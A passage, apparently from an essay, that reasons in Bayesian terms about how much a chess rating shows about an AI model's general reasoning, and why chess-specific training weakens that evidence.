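For an engine, the last fraction is 1 at any rating, because nothing that raises its rating affects what it can do outside chess.

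The fraction is also close to 1 for a language model trained heavily on chess. Training on millions of labelled positions will make a model good at chess whether or not it reasons well about other things. Its rating after such training is evidence of how good the data and method were. Queen's rating comes mostly from its Leela network, so it is almost no evidence of how well the surrounding language model would do at law or mathematics. If the chess training crowded out other material, a high rating could even be slight evidence of weaker abilities elsewhere.

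A 2700 rating could greatly raise the odds that a system is a strong reasoner only if the system is a general-purpose model, and failing to reach 2700 would lower those odds much less. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of strong reasoners and 0.2% of weak ones can reach 2700 without special chess training. Reaching it would multiply the odds that a model is a strong reasoner by ten. Failing to reach it would barely change them, multiplying them by 0.98/0.998, or about 0.98. This is consistent with the evidence so far, because no general-purpose model has reached 2700, including those that are excellent at mathematics and programming.

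Failing to reach a lower rating is slightly more informative than failing to reach 2700. If half of strong reasoners and a tenth of weak ones could reach 2000, falling short would multiply the odds that a system is a strong reasoner by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The prompt or the reasoning setting might still be the cause, as with GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro.

The factor of ten for a high rating holds only if the model had no special chess training. If the developer had trained it on billions of positions labelled by Stockfish, 90% of strong reasoners and 90% of weak ones might reach 2700, and the rating would not change the odds that the model is a strong reasoner. Anyone who reads a general-purpose model's rating as a sign of wider ability therefore needs to know what chess it trained on, and it would help to know how well it plays with its written reasoning switched off. A model that plays at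 2700 only when it can reason in writing is using an ability that it may also use elsewhere, while one that plays just as well without written reasoning has probably learned chess as a separate skill.
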